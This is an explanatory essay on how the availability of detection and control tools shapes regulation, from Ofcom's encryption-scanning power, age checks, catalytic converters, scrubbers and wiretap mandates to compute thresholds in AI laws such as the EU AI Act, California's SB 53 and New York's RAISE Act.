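The United Kingdom gave its communications regulator, Ofcom, the power to require scanning before a tool for doing so was available. Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom order a service to use "accredited technology" to find child abuse material, including in private messages. Ofcom can also order companies to use "best endeavours" to develop or find suitable technology themselves.

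Messaging companies said they could not comply without breaking encryption. On 6 September 2023 the minister Lord Parkinson told the House of Lords that Ofcom could issue a notice only "where technically feasible" and where the technology met accuracy standards, according to Computer Weekly's *UK minister fails to reassure tech companies over encryption risk*. Hansard's *Online Safety Bill* (2023) records Lord Moylan's objection that the clause itself contained no such condition. Parkinson replied that Ofcom could not require companies to use a technology if none met the requirements for accuracy and privacy.

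Opponents treated the statement as a retreat, but the government denied that its position had changed. Ministers still wanted access to abuse material in encrypted messages, and the wording of the power did not change. The lack of a tool seems to have affected the government's goals less than when it expected to use the power. The British case is therefore some evidence against the idea that governments want only what they can enforce.

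Three years later the power was still unused. The government published the accuracy standards on 4 September 2026, and by mid-November Ofcom had not announced that any product had met them. To meet them, a developer has to pass an audit of its evidence. Under Ofcom's *[DRAFT] Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA* (2026), published in May, assessors give 5 points for robust evidence, 1 for evidence with notable limitations and 0 for none. A product needs at least 80 per cent of the available points on how well its performance has held up in tests. If that part had five questions, a product could score 0 on one and still pass the part with full points on the other four.

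The draft asks developers to measure how often their product flags innocent material but sets no maximum, which makes it closer to a management-based rule than a limit on results. Accreditation also does not settle the encryption dispute. Ofcom would weigh the risks to an encrypted service only when deciding whether to issue a notice, according to its *Consideration of additional stakeholder responses to our December 2024 Technology Notices Consultation* (2026). *Breaking encryption is legally & practically unworkable* (2025), by the campaign group Index on Censorship, argues that any such notice would in effect end encrypted messaging in Britain and breach human rights law.

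Ofcom's ordinary safety codes show more clearly how the quality of a tool can change a rule. The minister Ian Murray put new codes before Parliament on 16 November 2026. *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026) describes hash matching for known abuse images and other tools for finding previously unidentified ones. Martin reports that large platforms will have to look for the unidentified images only in content that users share publicly.

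Ofcom had also planned to make platforms detect fraud automatically. It dropped that plan and kept the rule on images of child abuse because it had "a high degree of confidence" only in the tools for detecting those images. It said it would consult on other harms in 2027, so it was still interested in fraud. Ofcom's explanation is probably the plainest official statement in internet law that a missing tool narrowed a rule.

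### Proving that a user is old enough

A service can check a user's age by asking for a passport or a bank's confirmation, estimating it from a photograph of the user's face, or inferring it from what the user does online. Proof of identity tends to be more accurate, but it reveals more about the person and excludes people without documents. Face scans are easier to use, but they can only estimate age, and their mistakes matter most for people close to the legal age.

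Britain passed a law in 2017 requiring commercial pornography sites to check that visitors were adults. Although several companies had products ready, including one owned by a major operator of pornography sites, the government delayed the scheme repeatedly. In 2019 it discovered that it had failed to notify the EU of some details, and it abandoned the scheme that October. Ministers said they would pursue the same aim through a broader law on online harms. The Online Safety Act restored the duty, which took effect for pornography in July 2025.

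In August 2023, the Australian government declined to require age checks for pornography, saying the technology was immature. In 2024 it decided to fund a trial of age-checking products. Parliament passed a ban on social media accounts for under-16s in November 2024, about nine months before the trial's final report. The government would presumably have waited for the results if immature technology had been its real reason for holding back in 2023.

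Politics explains the change better. CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges* traces the ban to Peter Malinauskas, the premier of South Australia, whose wife urged him to act and who expected most parents to support him. The national government quickly followed, with support from both main parties. But uncertainty about the tools did affect the law, which gave platforms a year to prepare and requires them to take only "reasonable steps". It also forbids them from accepting only government identity documents as proof of age.

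The trial's final report concluded that age checks could work in Australia privately and effectively, though no single method suited every service. In early tests on school students, face scans estimated age to within 18 months in only 85 per cent of cases. A 15-year-old may be only weeks from the legal age of 16, so many errors around the cutoff were inevitable. Tightening the test would keep out more 15-year-olds but also turn away more 16-year-olds who are entitled to an account.

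The ban took effect on 10 December 2025. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, compared children's social media use before the ban and three months later. Reuters' *8 in 10 Australian Teens Still on Social Media* (2026) reports that the share of under-16s with an account fell from 52 to 42 per cent. Overall use, which includes browsing without an account, fell less, from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent, according to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*. A study in *The BMJ*, which followed 408 young people aged 12 to 17, found insufficient evidence of any substantial early effect.

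Roughly half of the under-16s who still had an account reported that nobody had asked them for proof of age, so many of the failures came from missing checks rather than inaccurate face scans. The Commissioner also found that platforms had let children repeat a check until they passed. If each attempt were independent, a test that wrongly passes a child one time in ten would pass about 65 per cent of children given ten tries.

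Biometric Update's *Australia expands eSafety powers, doubles penalties in platform accountability push* reports that the government responded in September 2026 by doubling the maximum fine and giving the Commissioner stronger powers to demand information. This resembles Becker's point that a heavier fine can make up for weak detection. HeadTopics' *Meta removes 1.5 million accounts in first year* reports that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, removed 750,000 accounts between July and the end of November, as many as it had removed before July. Meta credited better AI detection. Communications minister Anika Wells replied that the company should have used the technology a year earlier. The fines may have encouraged Meta to use it, though the company did not say so.

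Britain is following much the same order. Its technology secretary, Liz Kendall, announced a ban for under-16s in June 2026 and asked Ofcom which age checks worked at 16. Ofcom found four effective methods: matching a face to photo ID, digital identity services, banking-based checks and face scans. The Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom publishes assessment of age assurance methods* notes that there is less choice at 16 than at 18, because the available methods need photo ID from the start or as a backup. The government had already chosen the age limit, so the assessment could influence only the detailed rules.

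New York's law on addictive social media feeds instead sets minimum accuracy levels for age checks. From January 2027, each method of checking age must meet one level, and at least one method must meet a stricter level. Biometric Update's *New York age assurance certifications signal shift from rules to results* reports that eight suppliers have already passed, and that neither Australia nor Britain has set such minimums in its law. Coglianese and Lazer's framework would predict this shift from requiring reasonable effort to requiring a measured result once someone can test it.

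### When a tool counts against a law

Under the First Amendment, US courts usually apply *strict scrutiny* to laws that restrict protected speech because of its content. The government must then show that no less restrictive method would serve its purpose equally well. If a new tool provides such a method, the law becomes harder to defend, and a court may strike it down.

The Child Online Protection Act of 1998 made it a crime for commercial websites to show children sexual material that was harmful to them. A site had a defense if it required a credit card or another proof of age. In *Ashcroft v. ACLU* (2004), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to keep the law on hold because the government had not shown that filtering software on home computers would work less well than the law.

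Justice Kennedy, writing for the majority, observed that parents could install a filter without making adults identify themselves. A filter could also block foreign websites, which an American criminal law would struggle to reach. A commission that Congress had set up had rated filters more effective than age checks. Kennedy accepted that filters sometimes blocked harmless pages and missed harmful ones. He also noted that the evidence on technology was five years old, and the court sent the case back so both sides could update it. In dissent, Justice Breyer argued that filters were already available when Congress acted and had not solved the problem. He said they cost money and depended on parents to install them.

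Two decades later, in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that adults have no right to avoid age checks for material that a state may keep from children. The burden on adults was therefore only incidental, so the court applied a more lenient test. Under that test, Texas did not have to choose the least restrictive method, so the existence of filters was no longer enough to defeat the law.

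Thomas also wrote that smartphones and streaming video had given children constant access to pornography since the earlier cases. Pornography sites and other industries already commonly used the methods that Texas allowed, government ID and transaction records. The availability of age checks counted in favour of the Texas law in 2025, whereas the availability of a filter had counted against a law in 2004. The court had also changed the legal test, so the technology doesn't explain the whole difference. Justice Kagan, in dissent, would have kept strict scrutiny and asked whether Texas could protect children while burdening adults less.

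### Tools that spread to new purposes

Privacy campaigners object that monitoring tools usually end up being used for more than their original purpose (*function creep*). In 2004 the British internet provider BT built a system called Cleanfeed to block websites containing images of child abuse. In 2011 film studios persuaded the High Court to order BT to use it against Newzbin2, a site that helped people find pirated films. The studios already wanted to stop piracy, but because Cleanfeed existed, they could ask for a specific measure and BT could not credibly say that blocking was impossible.

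Hash matching has spread in a similar way. In May 2026 Ofcom recommended that certain services use it to find intimate images shared without consent, including sexual deepfakes (*Platforms should use detection technology to stop spread of illegal intimate images*). Many people would welcome this, since the victims want the pictures gone. It also affects regulatory intent, because a regulator that finds matching reliable for one kind of image can easily turn to it for the next.

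Supporters of scanning reply that legislators can write limits into the law and often do. Section 121 lets Ofcom order searches of private messages for child abuse material but not for terrorism. The EU's temporary exemption does not apply to encrypted messages. In India, authorities can make large messaging services identify who first sent a message, but *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* notes that they may do so only for serious offences and only when less intrusive means would not work.

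Such limits have some effect. The EU's expiry date let opponents end the scanning exemption without passing a law against it. But the exemption came back within four months, and governments now want to make it permanent. A legal limit is also harder to check when the tool works from a list of hashes. A messaging company can't tell from a hash whether the original picture shows child abuse or a banned political poster, so users have to trust whoever compiles the list.

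## Can a law bring a missing tool into existence?

Ofcom has not yet used its power to make messaging companies develop better scanning tools, so it is too early to know whether such an order would work. Laws about cars, power stations and telephones have a longer record. In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require new cars sold in the county to carry a device that reduced smog, but the lack of a suitable device blocked the rule. The county's lawyer advised that any such rule would be void until "a satisfactory device is perfected and available on the market", according to the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006).

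In 1970 Congress set emissions limits that no car on sale could meet. How far a technology-forcing rule can go beyond the available tools depends partly on how the term is defined. *Experiments in technology forcing* (Gerard and Lave, 2007) applies it to any standard that existing technology can't meet. The National Research Council applies it only to standards for which somebody has already demonstrated a feasible solution in an experiment or a pilot. Under that narrower definition, a law can force a device onto the market only if somebody has already invented it.

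### Why a company might prefer to fail

A company will spend money on a missing device only if it expects the law's deadline to hold. In a hypothetical example, a carmaker can develop a cleaner engine for 100 and fit it to its cars for 400. If the deadline holds and the carmaker isn't ready, it loses 2,000 in sales, so it will spend the 500 if it is sure of the deadline.

But suppose the company thinks the government will probably give way if no carmaker is ready, and puts the chance that the deadline holds at 20 per cent. Doing nothing then has an expected cost of 0.2 × 2,000 = 400. Developing the engine costs 500, because the government will certainly enforce a limit that the company has shown it can meet. The company does better by failing. It should invest only if

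R + C < qL

where R is the cost of research, C the cost of fitting the device, L the loss from missing an enforced deadline, and q the chance that the government enforces the deadline when the company isn't ready. Here q must be above 25 per cent. A harsher penalty may not help. If a loss of 4,000 would close factories, and the government were therefore half as likely to impose it, the expected cost of doing nothing would still be 400.

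Rivalry between companies can change this. *The strategic use of innovation to influence regulatory standards* (Puller, 2006) models a regulator that announces a standard, watches how much companies innovate and then revises the standard. A single company has a reason to hold back, since progress invites a stricter rule, but a company with competitors may want the stricter rule because it will cost them more than it costs the company itself. Whirlpool, for example, invested heavily in efficient refrigerators and then lobbied for tougher efficiency standards. In the invented example, a rival with a working engine would let the government enforce the deadline without shutting down the whole industry. If that raised the chance of enforcement to 80 per cent, doing nothing would cost 1,600.

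Carmakers would therefore all gain by agreeing that none of them would be first. California gave them a further reason to do so in the early 1960s, when it required a pollution control only after regulators had certified two devices that worked at a reasonable cost. According to Miller and Solomon's *A Brief History of Technology-Forcing Motor Vehicle Regulations* (2009), the major carmakers said in March 1964 that they could not meet the state's exhaust standard until 1967. Three months later the state certified four devices, all from independent manufacturers, and required compliance in 1966. By August the carmakers had announced engine modifications of their own that would be ready in time. They used none of the independent devices, and many of the independent developers left the field.

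In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the carmakers for conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in pollution controls. The companies settled that October. The settlement barred them for 13 years from exchanging unpublished technical information about pollution controls or submitting joint statements to the agencies that set emission standards. This made it harder for them to present a united front just before Congress acted.

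### A 90 per cent cut by 1975

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required new cars to emit 90 per cent less carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons (unburnt fuel) by 1975, and 90 per cent less nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress let carmakers choose how to meet the limits. The fine for each car that failed was up to $10,000, more than most cars cost. Senator Edmund Muskie, the chief sponsor, argued that protecting health might mean asking industries "to do what seems to be impossible at the present time".

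Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*, by the legal scholar Ann Carlson, describes how the engineer Eugene Houdry had already invented a rudimentary catalytic converter by the late 1950s. In the device, exhaust flows over small amounts of platinum or similar metals, which help carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons combine with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. But the lead in most petrol stopped the metals from working, and nobody had tested the converter in extreme heat or cold.

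The EPA ordered petrol stations to sell unleaded petrol in time for the 1975 models. Carmakers could hardly have made it available on their own, since oil companies had little reason to supply a fuel that no car needed.

Ford had told Congress it would be unable to make cars after 1 January 1975. In 1972 the carmakers asked for the one-year extension that the law allowed. The EPA's administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused, having concluded that the technology was "probably adequate", according to Time's *Environment*. The companies sued, and the D.C. Circuit sent the decision back to the EPA in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* (1973). The judges worried that Ford, which seemed to be ahead of its rivals, would have wasted its money if it prepared for the strict limits and the EPA then relaxed them because the others weren't ready.

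In April 1973 Ruckelshaus granted the extra year. Time reported that carmakers had asked him to leave the national limits unchanged in the meantime and try converters only in California. He accepted the California trial but also tightened the limits elsewhere, setting an interim national carbon monoxide limit of 15 grams a mile. California was the country's largest car market, so carmakers had good reason to build cars that met its rules. Carlson argues that the technology would have developed more slowly without the state's pressure.

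According to the National Research Council, no new car sold in the United States in 1974 had a catalytic converter, but about 81 per cent of those sold in 1975 had the basic type. General Motors had said in 1973 that fitting converters to its 1975 models was out of the question. According to a magazine article reprinted in the Congressional Record, 85 per cent of its cars had them by March 1975, and the converters saved more in fuel than they cost.

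General Motors and Ford invested heavily, but Chrysler may have held back from research because it doubted that regulators would enforce the law's deadline. Hudson, in *Regulator credibility*, attributes this explanation to Gerard and Lave's *Implementing technology-forcing policies* (2005).

The full limits were repeatedly delayed. In 1974 Congress postponed two of them until 1978, according to the EPA timeline *Milestones In Auto Emissions Control*. In June 1975 President Ford asked for a freeze until 1981, as the White House's *Press Conference of Frank Zarb* (1975) records. MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* lists the new dates Congress set in 1977.

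| Pollutant | Limit and date in the 1970 law | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 0.41 grams a mile by 1975 | In force from 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 3.4 grams a mile by 1975 | Fully in force by 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 0.4 grams a mile by 1976 | Relaxed to 1 gram from 1981; the original limit arrived in the mid-1990s |

The law got converters into most cars on time, but carmakers met two of its targets five to eight years late and the third, for nitrogen oxides, nearly 20 years late. Nitrogen oxides were harder to control because they require a *three-way catalyst*, which can clean up all three pollutants only when the engine burns air and fuel in almost exactly the right proportion. To maintain that proportion, carmakers added an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and a computer that adjusted the fuel. Johnson (2016), in *Environmental regulation and technological development in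 the U.S. auto industry*, notes that nobody in the 1970s expected emission rules to lead to computerized cars.

Those computers made another rule possible. From 1981, General Motors and Ford used them to diagnose faults, mainly to help mechanics. California's regulators saw that the same system could show whether a car's pollution controls still worked, and they expanded it and made it compulsory. The emission limits had forced carmakers to build an intervention tool. It came with a monitoring tool that regulators had not asked for, and they then wanted a rule that used it.

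In *Regulating Untaxable Externalities*, Jacobsen, Sallee and colleagues find that new US cars emit over 99 per cent less pollution per mile than they did when standards began in 1967, and attribute most of the fall to the standards. They also point out that governments limit emissions per mile because a tax on each car's actual pollution is technologically infeasible. So the lack of a monitoring tool affected the form of the rule even in the best-known case of technology forcing.

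According to the National Research Council, European governments required new emission controls only after the devices had succeeded in the American market. The United States had responded to the same lack of devices by setting a deadline. This difference suggests that how much tools constrain a government's aims depends partly on the government. Europe was also able to wait because American buyers were paying for the development.

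### Did rules or research money produce scrubbers?

Governments can also pay for research and regulate once the device is ready. London power stations had used sulphur dioxide scrubbers from 1926, and the US government had funded research on controlling sulphur dioxide since 1955. Yet in 1971 only three commercial scrubbers were operating at American power plants.

Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005), in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation*, counted US patents for controlling sulphur dioxide. Before 1970 inventors filed at most four a year, despite research funding and three earlier federal laws. After Congress passed the 1970 Act, which led to national limits, the number never fell below 76 a year. In their analysis, the timing of laws, including a serious but failed attempt to pass one in 1987, explained 39 per cent of the variation in patent numbers in a broad set of patents and 64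 per cent in a narrower one. Public research spending explained 4 per cent in the broad set and almost none in the narrow one.

This comparison probably understates the value of research money. A patent is most useful to someone who expects customers, and only a rule makes power companies buy scrubbers. The researchers also had to judge when inventors were responding to each law, which left some room to fit the legal explanation to the data. Much of the public money went into work that doesn't show up in patents. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power station in Tennessee Valley Authority territory, and Taylor and colleagues call that test site key to the scrubbers used around the world today.

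Research money also helped the rule survive. Power companies sued over the 1971 standards for new plants, arguing that scrubbers were unproven. The EPA increased its research spending to demonstrate that they worked, and that spending peaked in 1975. The rule gave the government more reason to build the demonstrations, which may have kept the rule from failing in court.

The strictness of the standards influenced what people invented. Until 1979 a power plant could often comply by washing some of the sulphur out of its coal, and patents for doing so grew quickly. Under the stricter 1979 standards, washing alone was no longer enough at new plants, and those patents fell sharply. Experts also told the researchers that the prospect of a new law had driven a burst of patents in 1988.

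A law that forces a tool into use doesn't necessarily give anyone a reason to make it better at what the government wants it to do. By 1989 the best scrubbers removed 95 per cent of the sulphur dioxide, and the cost of building one halved over about 20 years. But *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, which used data from individual plants, found that patents from before 1990 mainly made scrubbers cheaper to run, with little evidence that the patents helped scrubbers remove more pollution. A plant that had to install a scrubber gained from lower running costs but got nothing for doing better than the standard.

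### Building wiretaps into the telephone network

Congress has also forced the development of monitoring tools. The stack monitors it required for sulphur dioxide trading were already on sale, but in 1994 it required telephone companies to provide wiretapping tools they had not built. Police had long tapped calls by attaching equipment to a suspect's line, but digital switches, call forwarding and mobile phones were making that harder. The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), the wiretap law Lessig used as an example, gave companies four years to ensure that they could isolate a suspect's calls, and the numbers dialled, when a court ordered it.

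The law authorised $500 million to adapt existing equipment. If the government chose not to pay for an upgrade, equipment installed by the start of 1995 counted as compliant until the phone company replaced or substantially changed it. Companies generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves. The FBI spent much of the money on software licences from telephone switch makers, so that phone companies could install the new functions without buying them.

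Congress barred the FBI from dictating designs and let the industry write technical standards. This gave engineers freedom but left the law's requirements open to dispute. The industry published a standard in December 1997, less than a year before the main deadline of October 1998. The FBI objected that the standard lacked nine capabilities, such as telling police when someone joins or leaves a conference call. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) moved the main deadline to June 2000. It accepted six of the FBI's nine requests, lost part of the resulting court case, and set a deadline of June 2002 for the disputed functions.

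This tool was easier to force into existence than the converter because police already knew how to tap a call and most of the work was software. The penalty was also credible because a court could fine a company up to $10,000 a day, which would hurt the company without shutting down its network. But a court could order a company to comply only if compliance was reasonably achievable and police had no reasonable alternative.

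In 2005, once phone companies had the capability, the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect with ordinary phones, and gave them until May 2007 to comply. This fits the idea that a working tool encourages wider rules, although the FBI would probably have wanted access to internet calls anyway.

A system built to let police listen to calls can also let intruders listen. In 2004 and 2005 intruders activated interception software inside Vodafone's Greek network and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. CALEA did not apply in Greece, but the switches contained the same kind of function. In November 2024 the US government said that hackers linked to China had broken into American telecoms companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. CALEA does not explain the whole breach, because the hackers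 also stole call records and were helped by poor security in ordinary network equipment.

In January 2025 the FCC ruled that CALEA itself requires companies to secure their networks against unlawful access, but it withdrew the ruling that November. Congress had not included the tool's security costs in the $500 million, and they appeared decades after the argument about who should pay to build it.

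### A car that can tell when its driver is drunk

A 2021 US law requires a tool that would both monitor drivers and intervene. Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act directed the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) to require technology in new cars that uses driving behaviour or blood alcohol to detect an impaired driver, and then prevents or limits driving. The technology must be *passive*, meaning the driver does nothing to operate it. This excludes the breath-test locks that states already use for convicted drunk drivers, although NHTSA considers those locks effective.

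Public research had begun long before, in 2008, when NHTSA and a carmakers' non-profit group started a programme to develop two alcohol sensors, one that samples the air a driver breathes out and another that reads alcohol through the skin. In early 2026, Jalopnik's *Congress Votes Not To Repeal Mandatory Kill Switch* found the programme still promising on its website that sensors would be in consumer cars by 2024. By then, 18 years after the programme began, no car in production could passively detect a driver over the legal limit.

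The law gave NHTSA until 15 November 2024 to issue a final rule. It allowed an extension of up to three years if a rule could not meet the ordinary requirements for US car safety standards, which must be practicable and written in objective terms. If the agency misses the deadline, it must explain why to Congress every year. NHTSA asked the public for information in January 2024, an early step before a proposed rule, and then missed the deadline.

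NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), sent to Congress in February, gives no date for a rule. It says Americans make about 227 billion car trips a year and that even 99.9 per cent accuracy could cause "millions to tens of millions" of errors. If the error rate applied equally to every trip, there would be about 227 million errors. Drivers made an estimated 127 million trips while impaired by alcohol in 2020, so about 36 per cent of alarms would then be correct. The true share might be higher, because a sensor should rarely mistake a driver who has drunk nothing for one over the limit. NHTSA says the error rate near the limit is still unacceptably high, but it has not decided how accurate the technology must be.

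The agency also lacks a tool for testing alcohol sensors. A safety standard needs a test that gives the same result each time, so NHTSA has built a prototype machine that imitates a drunk person's breath. It needs to try such machines in cars with built-in alcohol sensors, but no production car has them. Carmakers have little reason to install sensors before a rule exists, and NHTSA says it can't write the rule without a test. It is also unclear what a car should do if it detects a drunk driver at speed, since stopping in a traffic lane could cause a crash.

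The campaign group Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD, 2026) says the technology already exists. The carmakers' trade association told regulators in 2024 that much more research was needed, according to The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers*. It warned that one false alarm in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers a day. The figure would be about 62,000 based on NHTSA's count of trips. The carmakers' concern is reasonable, but they would have an incentive to raise it even if the sensors were nearly ready.

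The missed deadline is weak evidence that the sensors are impossible. By December 2024 NHTSA had completed only 38 of the 57 rules that Congress ordered in its last three transport laws, and the agency's staff has since fallen 30 per cent from its 2024 peak, according to Land Line's *The case for pumping the brakes on truck mandates*. One unfinished rule, due in 2015, merely updates the tests for truck tyres.

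Opponents have tried to end the mandate. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 268 to 164 against removing the mandate's funding. Representative Thomas Massie, who proposed the cut, argued that breath-test locks for convicted drivers would be less invasive, as Reason's *All New Cars Could Have Mandatory Surveillance Tech* (2026) reports. In April Representative Chip Roy tried to attach a repeal to a bill on foreign surveillance. Other members of Congress want NHTSA to move faster, and Dingell and Lujan (2025) pressed the agency's new head to carry out the law.

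NHTSA had still not proposed a rule by late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026), a column critical of the mandate. Even the longest extension would end in November 2027. Congress may reconsider the mandate in its next major transport bill, which Land Line expects to slip into 2027 (*Dec. 11 highway bill deadline looms. What does it mean?*). The sensors might reach the market without the mandate, because the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety plans to count features that address impaired driving towards its top safety award by 2030.

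### What made a deadline believable

The successful laws had a measurable target, a technology that already worked somewhere, a penalty that fell on the companies able to build it, and a way to postpone the deadline without dropping the requirement. California's 1990 order that carmakers sell zero-emission cars shows what can happen when the technology is too far from ready.

| Law | Target | State of the technology | Who loses if the tool is late | How delay worked |
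|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car emissions, 1970 | Grams per mile in a standard test | Rudimentary converter | Carmakers, through fines or lost sales | Extra year with interim limits, while California went first |
| Scrubbers, 1970s | Limits on sulphur dioxide | In use in London since 1926 | Power companies | Lawsuits until 1976 |
| Zero-emission cars, 1990 | Share of cars sold | Few commercially feasible cars | Carmakers | California cut back the schedule several times |
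| Wiretaps, 1994 | List of functions, disputed until 2002 | Known methods, new software | Phone companies | FCC extensions |
| Impaired drivers, 2021 | No accuracy level yet | Prototypes | No company until a rule exists | Up to three years, then annual reports |

The main difference between the impaired-driving law and the 1970 Act is who must meet the deadline. In 1970 Congress gave carmakers an emissions limit and a date to meet it, but in 2021 it gave the deadline to an agency, so a carmaker that makes no progress on sensors has broken no rule. The 2021 law's extension clause also requires nothing of carmakers during a delay, whereas the 1973 extension came with limits strict enough to put converters in most new cars. An interim rule might have required a dashboard warning first, since a false warning does far less harm than a car that won't start.

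Five cases are too few to show which condition matters most, and it is easier to see in hindsight that a technology was nearly ready. Regulators can't rely on companies that would benefit from a delay to tell them what is possible. In 1973, for example, General Motors said converters were out of the question for its 1975 models. The four devices that California certified in 1964 show the value of independent developers, although the state's own process then drove many of them away. ITIF's *When Does Environmental Regulation Stimulate Technological Innovation?* (2018) lists 12 conditions that make innovation more likely, including that regulators understand the industry and that higher authorities are unlikely to force the regulator to relax its requirements.

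The history of airbags suggests how much that last condition can matter. The US transport department issued an airbag mandate in 1969, but airbags became compulsory only nearly 20 years later. Gerard and Lave point to politics and the way regulators carried out the two policies to explain why catalytic converters succeeded so much sooner, and conclude that neither cost nor complexity accounts for the difference. The department had written the airbag requirement itself, so a new administration could try to withdraw it. The Reagan administration did so in 1981, but the Supreme Court overruled it. Congress had set the emission limits in law, so carmakers who wanted to escape them altogether had to persuade Congress to change it.

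## Why do so many AI rules rest on computing power and company documents?

Congress could limit car exhaust because engineers knew how to measure grams of pollution per mile. No comparable test measures how dangerous an AI model is. Most laws on powerful models instead use a *compute threshold*, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Companies above the threshold mostly have to write safety plans, publish them and report serious incidents.

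### How to estimate training compute

Developers of language models usually estimate training compute as

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. When a model predicts a token, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six per weight per token.

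The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training compute was roughly

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is almost four times the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵, but well under half of the 10²⁶ that several American states use.

The formula needs adjusting for newer designs. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, so N should count only that fraction. Developers also train models by having them attempt problems and rewarding good answers, and the formula leaves out the computing used to generate those attempts.

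An outsider could independently estimate the computing power used to train a model from the number of chips, their speed and how long they ran, but would need the company's records. *Position*, which compared policy documents from the EU, the United States and China with the available tools, found in 2024 that nobody had a method to verify whether a large model was being trained. Thresholds based on computing power therefore depend on developers counting it honestly.

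### Where governments drew the line

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". These are mainly models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model qualifies once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer must then notify the European Commission, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold, using evidence such as test results and numbers of users.

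In the preamble, lawmakers called training compute "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities". They also noted that developers allocate compute in advance, so developers can tell before training ends whether a model will exceed the threshold. Lawmakers chose compute as a proxy for capabilities partly because companies could count it early. This is good evidence that the available measure influenced which models the rule covers, though it doesn't show that the measure made the EU want a rule.

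A few months earlier, in October 2023, President Biden's executive order had required companies to tell the US government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including how they protected the weights and what their safety tests found. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. Officials evidently knew that the same amount of computing could be more dangerous in one field than another. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the higher threshold remained in state laws.

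| Rule | Compute threshold | Main duties | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological models | Report training plans, security and test results | Revoked |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵, as a presumption | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Duties began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | 10²⁶, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish safety frameworks, report incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
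| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Same as California | Similar, with registration and a 72-hour limit for incident reports | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | 10²⁶ | Similar, with yearly independent audits | Starts in January 2027 |

California's legislators also set criteria for a threshold. The law, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple this is to determine, and whether anyone else can verify the answer. Even a perfect measure of danger would do badly on these criteria if only the developer could take it, and only after training.

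The same law gives a reason for choosing compute that has little to do with measuring danger. Legislators wanted to track the most advanced models "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". Training above 10²⁶ FLOP is expensive, so the threshold exempts small companies almost automatically. Legislators might therefore have kept it even with a good test of danger.

The first version of New York's act relied even more heavily on computing. *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (Touma, 2026) explains that this version covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. It also covered models made by *distillation*, which means training a smaller model on a larger one's output, if the computing cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature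 would rewrite it.

Under the final version of New York's RAISE Act, signed in March 2026, a company counts as a large developer if it has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and has more than $500 million in annual revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the revenue test replaced one based on computing costs. The final version also dropped the separate test for distilled models. Regulators can check revenue more easily than computing costs, but revenue is an even weaker indicator of what a model can do.

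### Why dangerous abilities are rarely the trigger

A legal threshold for dangerous abilities would need a test that gives different testers much the same result. But a model's score can depend heavily on how hard the testers try. A model may succeed at tasks it failed before if testers give it clearer instructions, extra software or more attempts, so results from two companies are hard to compare unless they used the same methods. According to *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023), testing is also difficult because language models give open-ended answers and test questions can leak into their training data.

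A poor score is also hard to interpret, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may have failed to bring it out. Evaluations are expensive, and they come too late for a government that wants notice of a training run. Developers still do most of the testing, and a company about to release a product has little reason to look for results that would delay the release.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which makes it easier to find out what a model can do. But CAISI works under agreements with the companies, which makes its evaluations a weak basis for a legal threshold.

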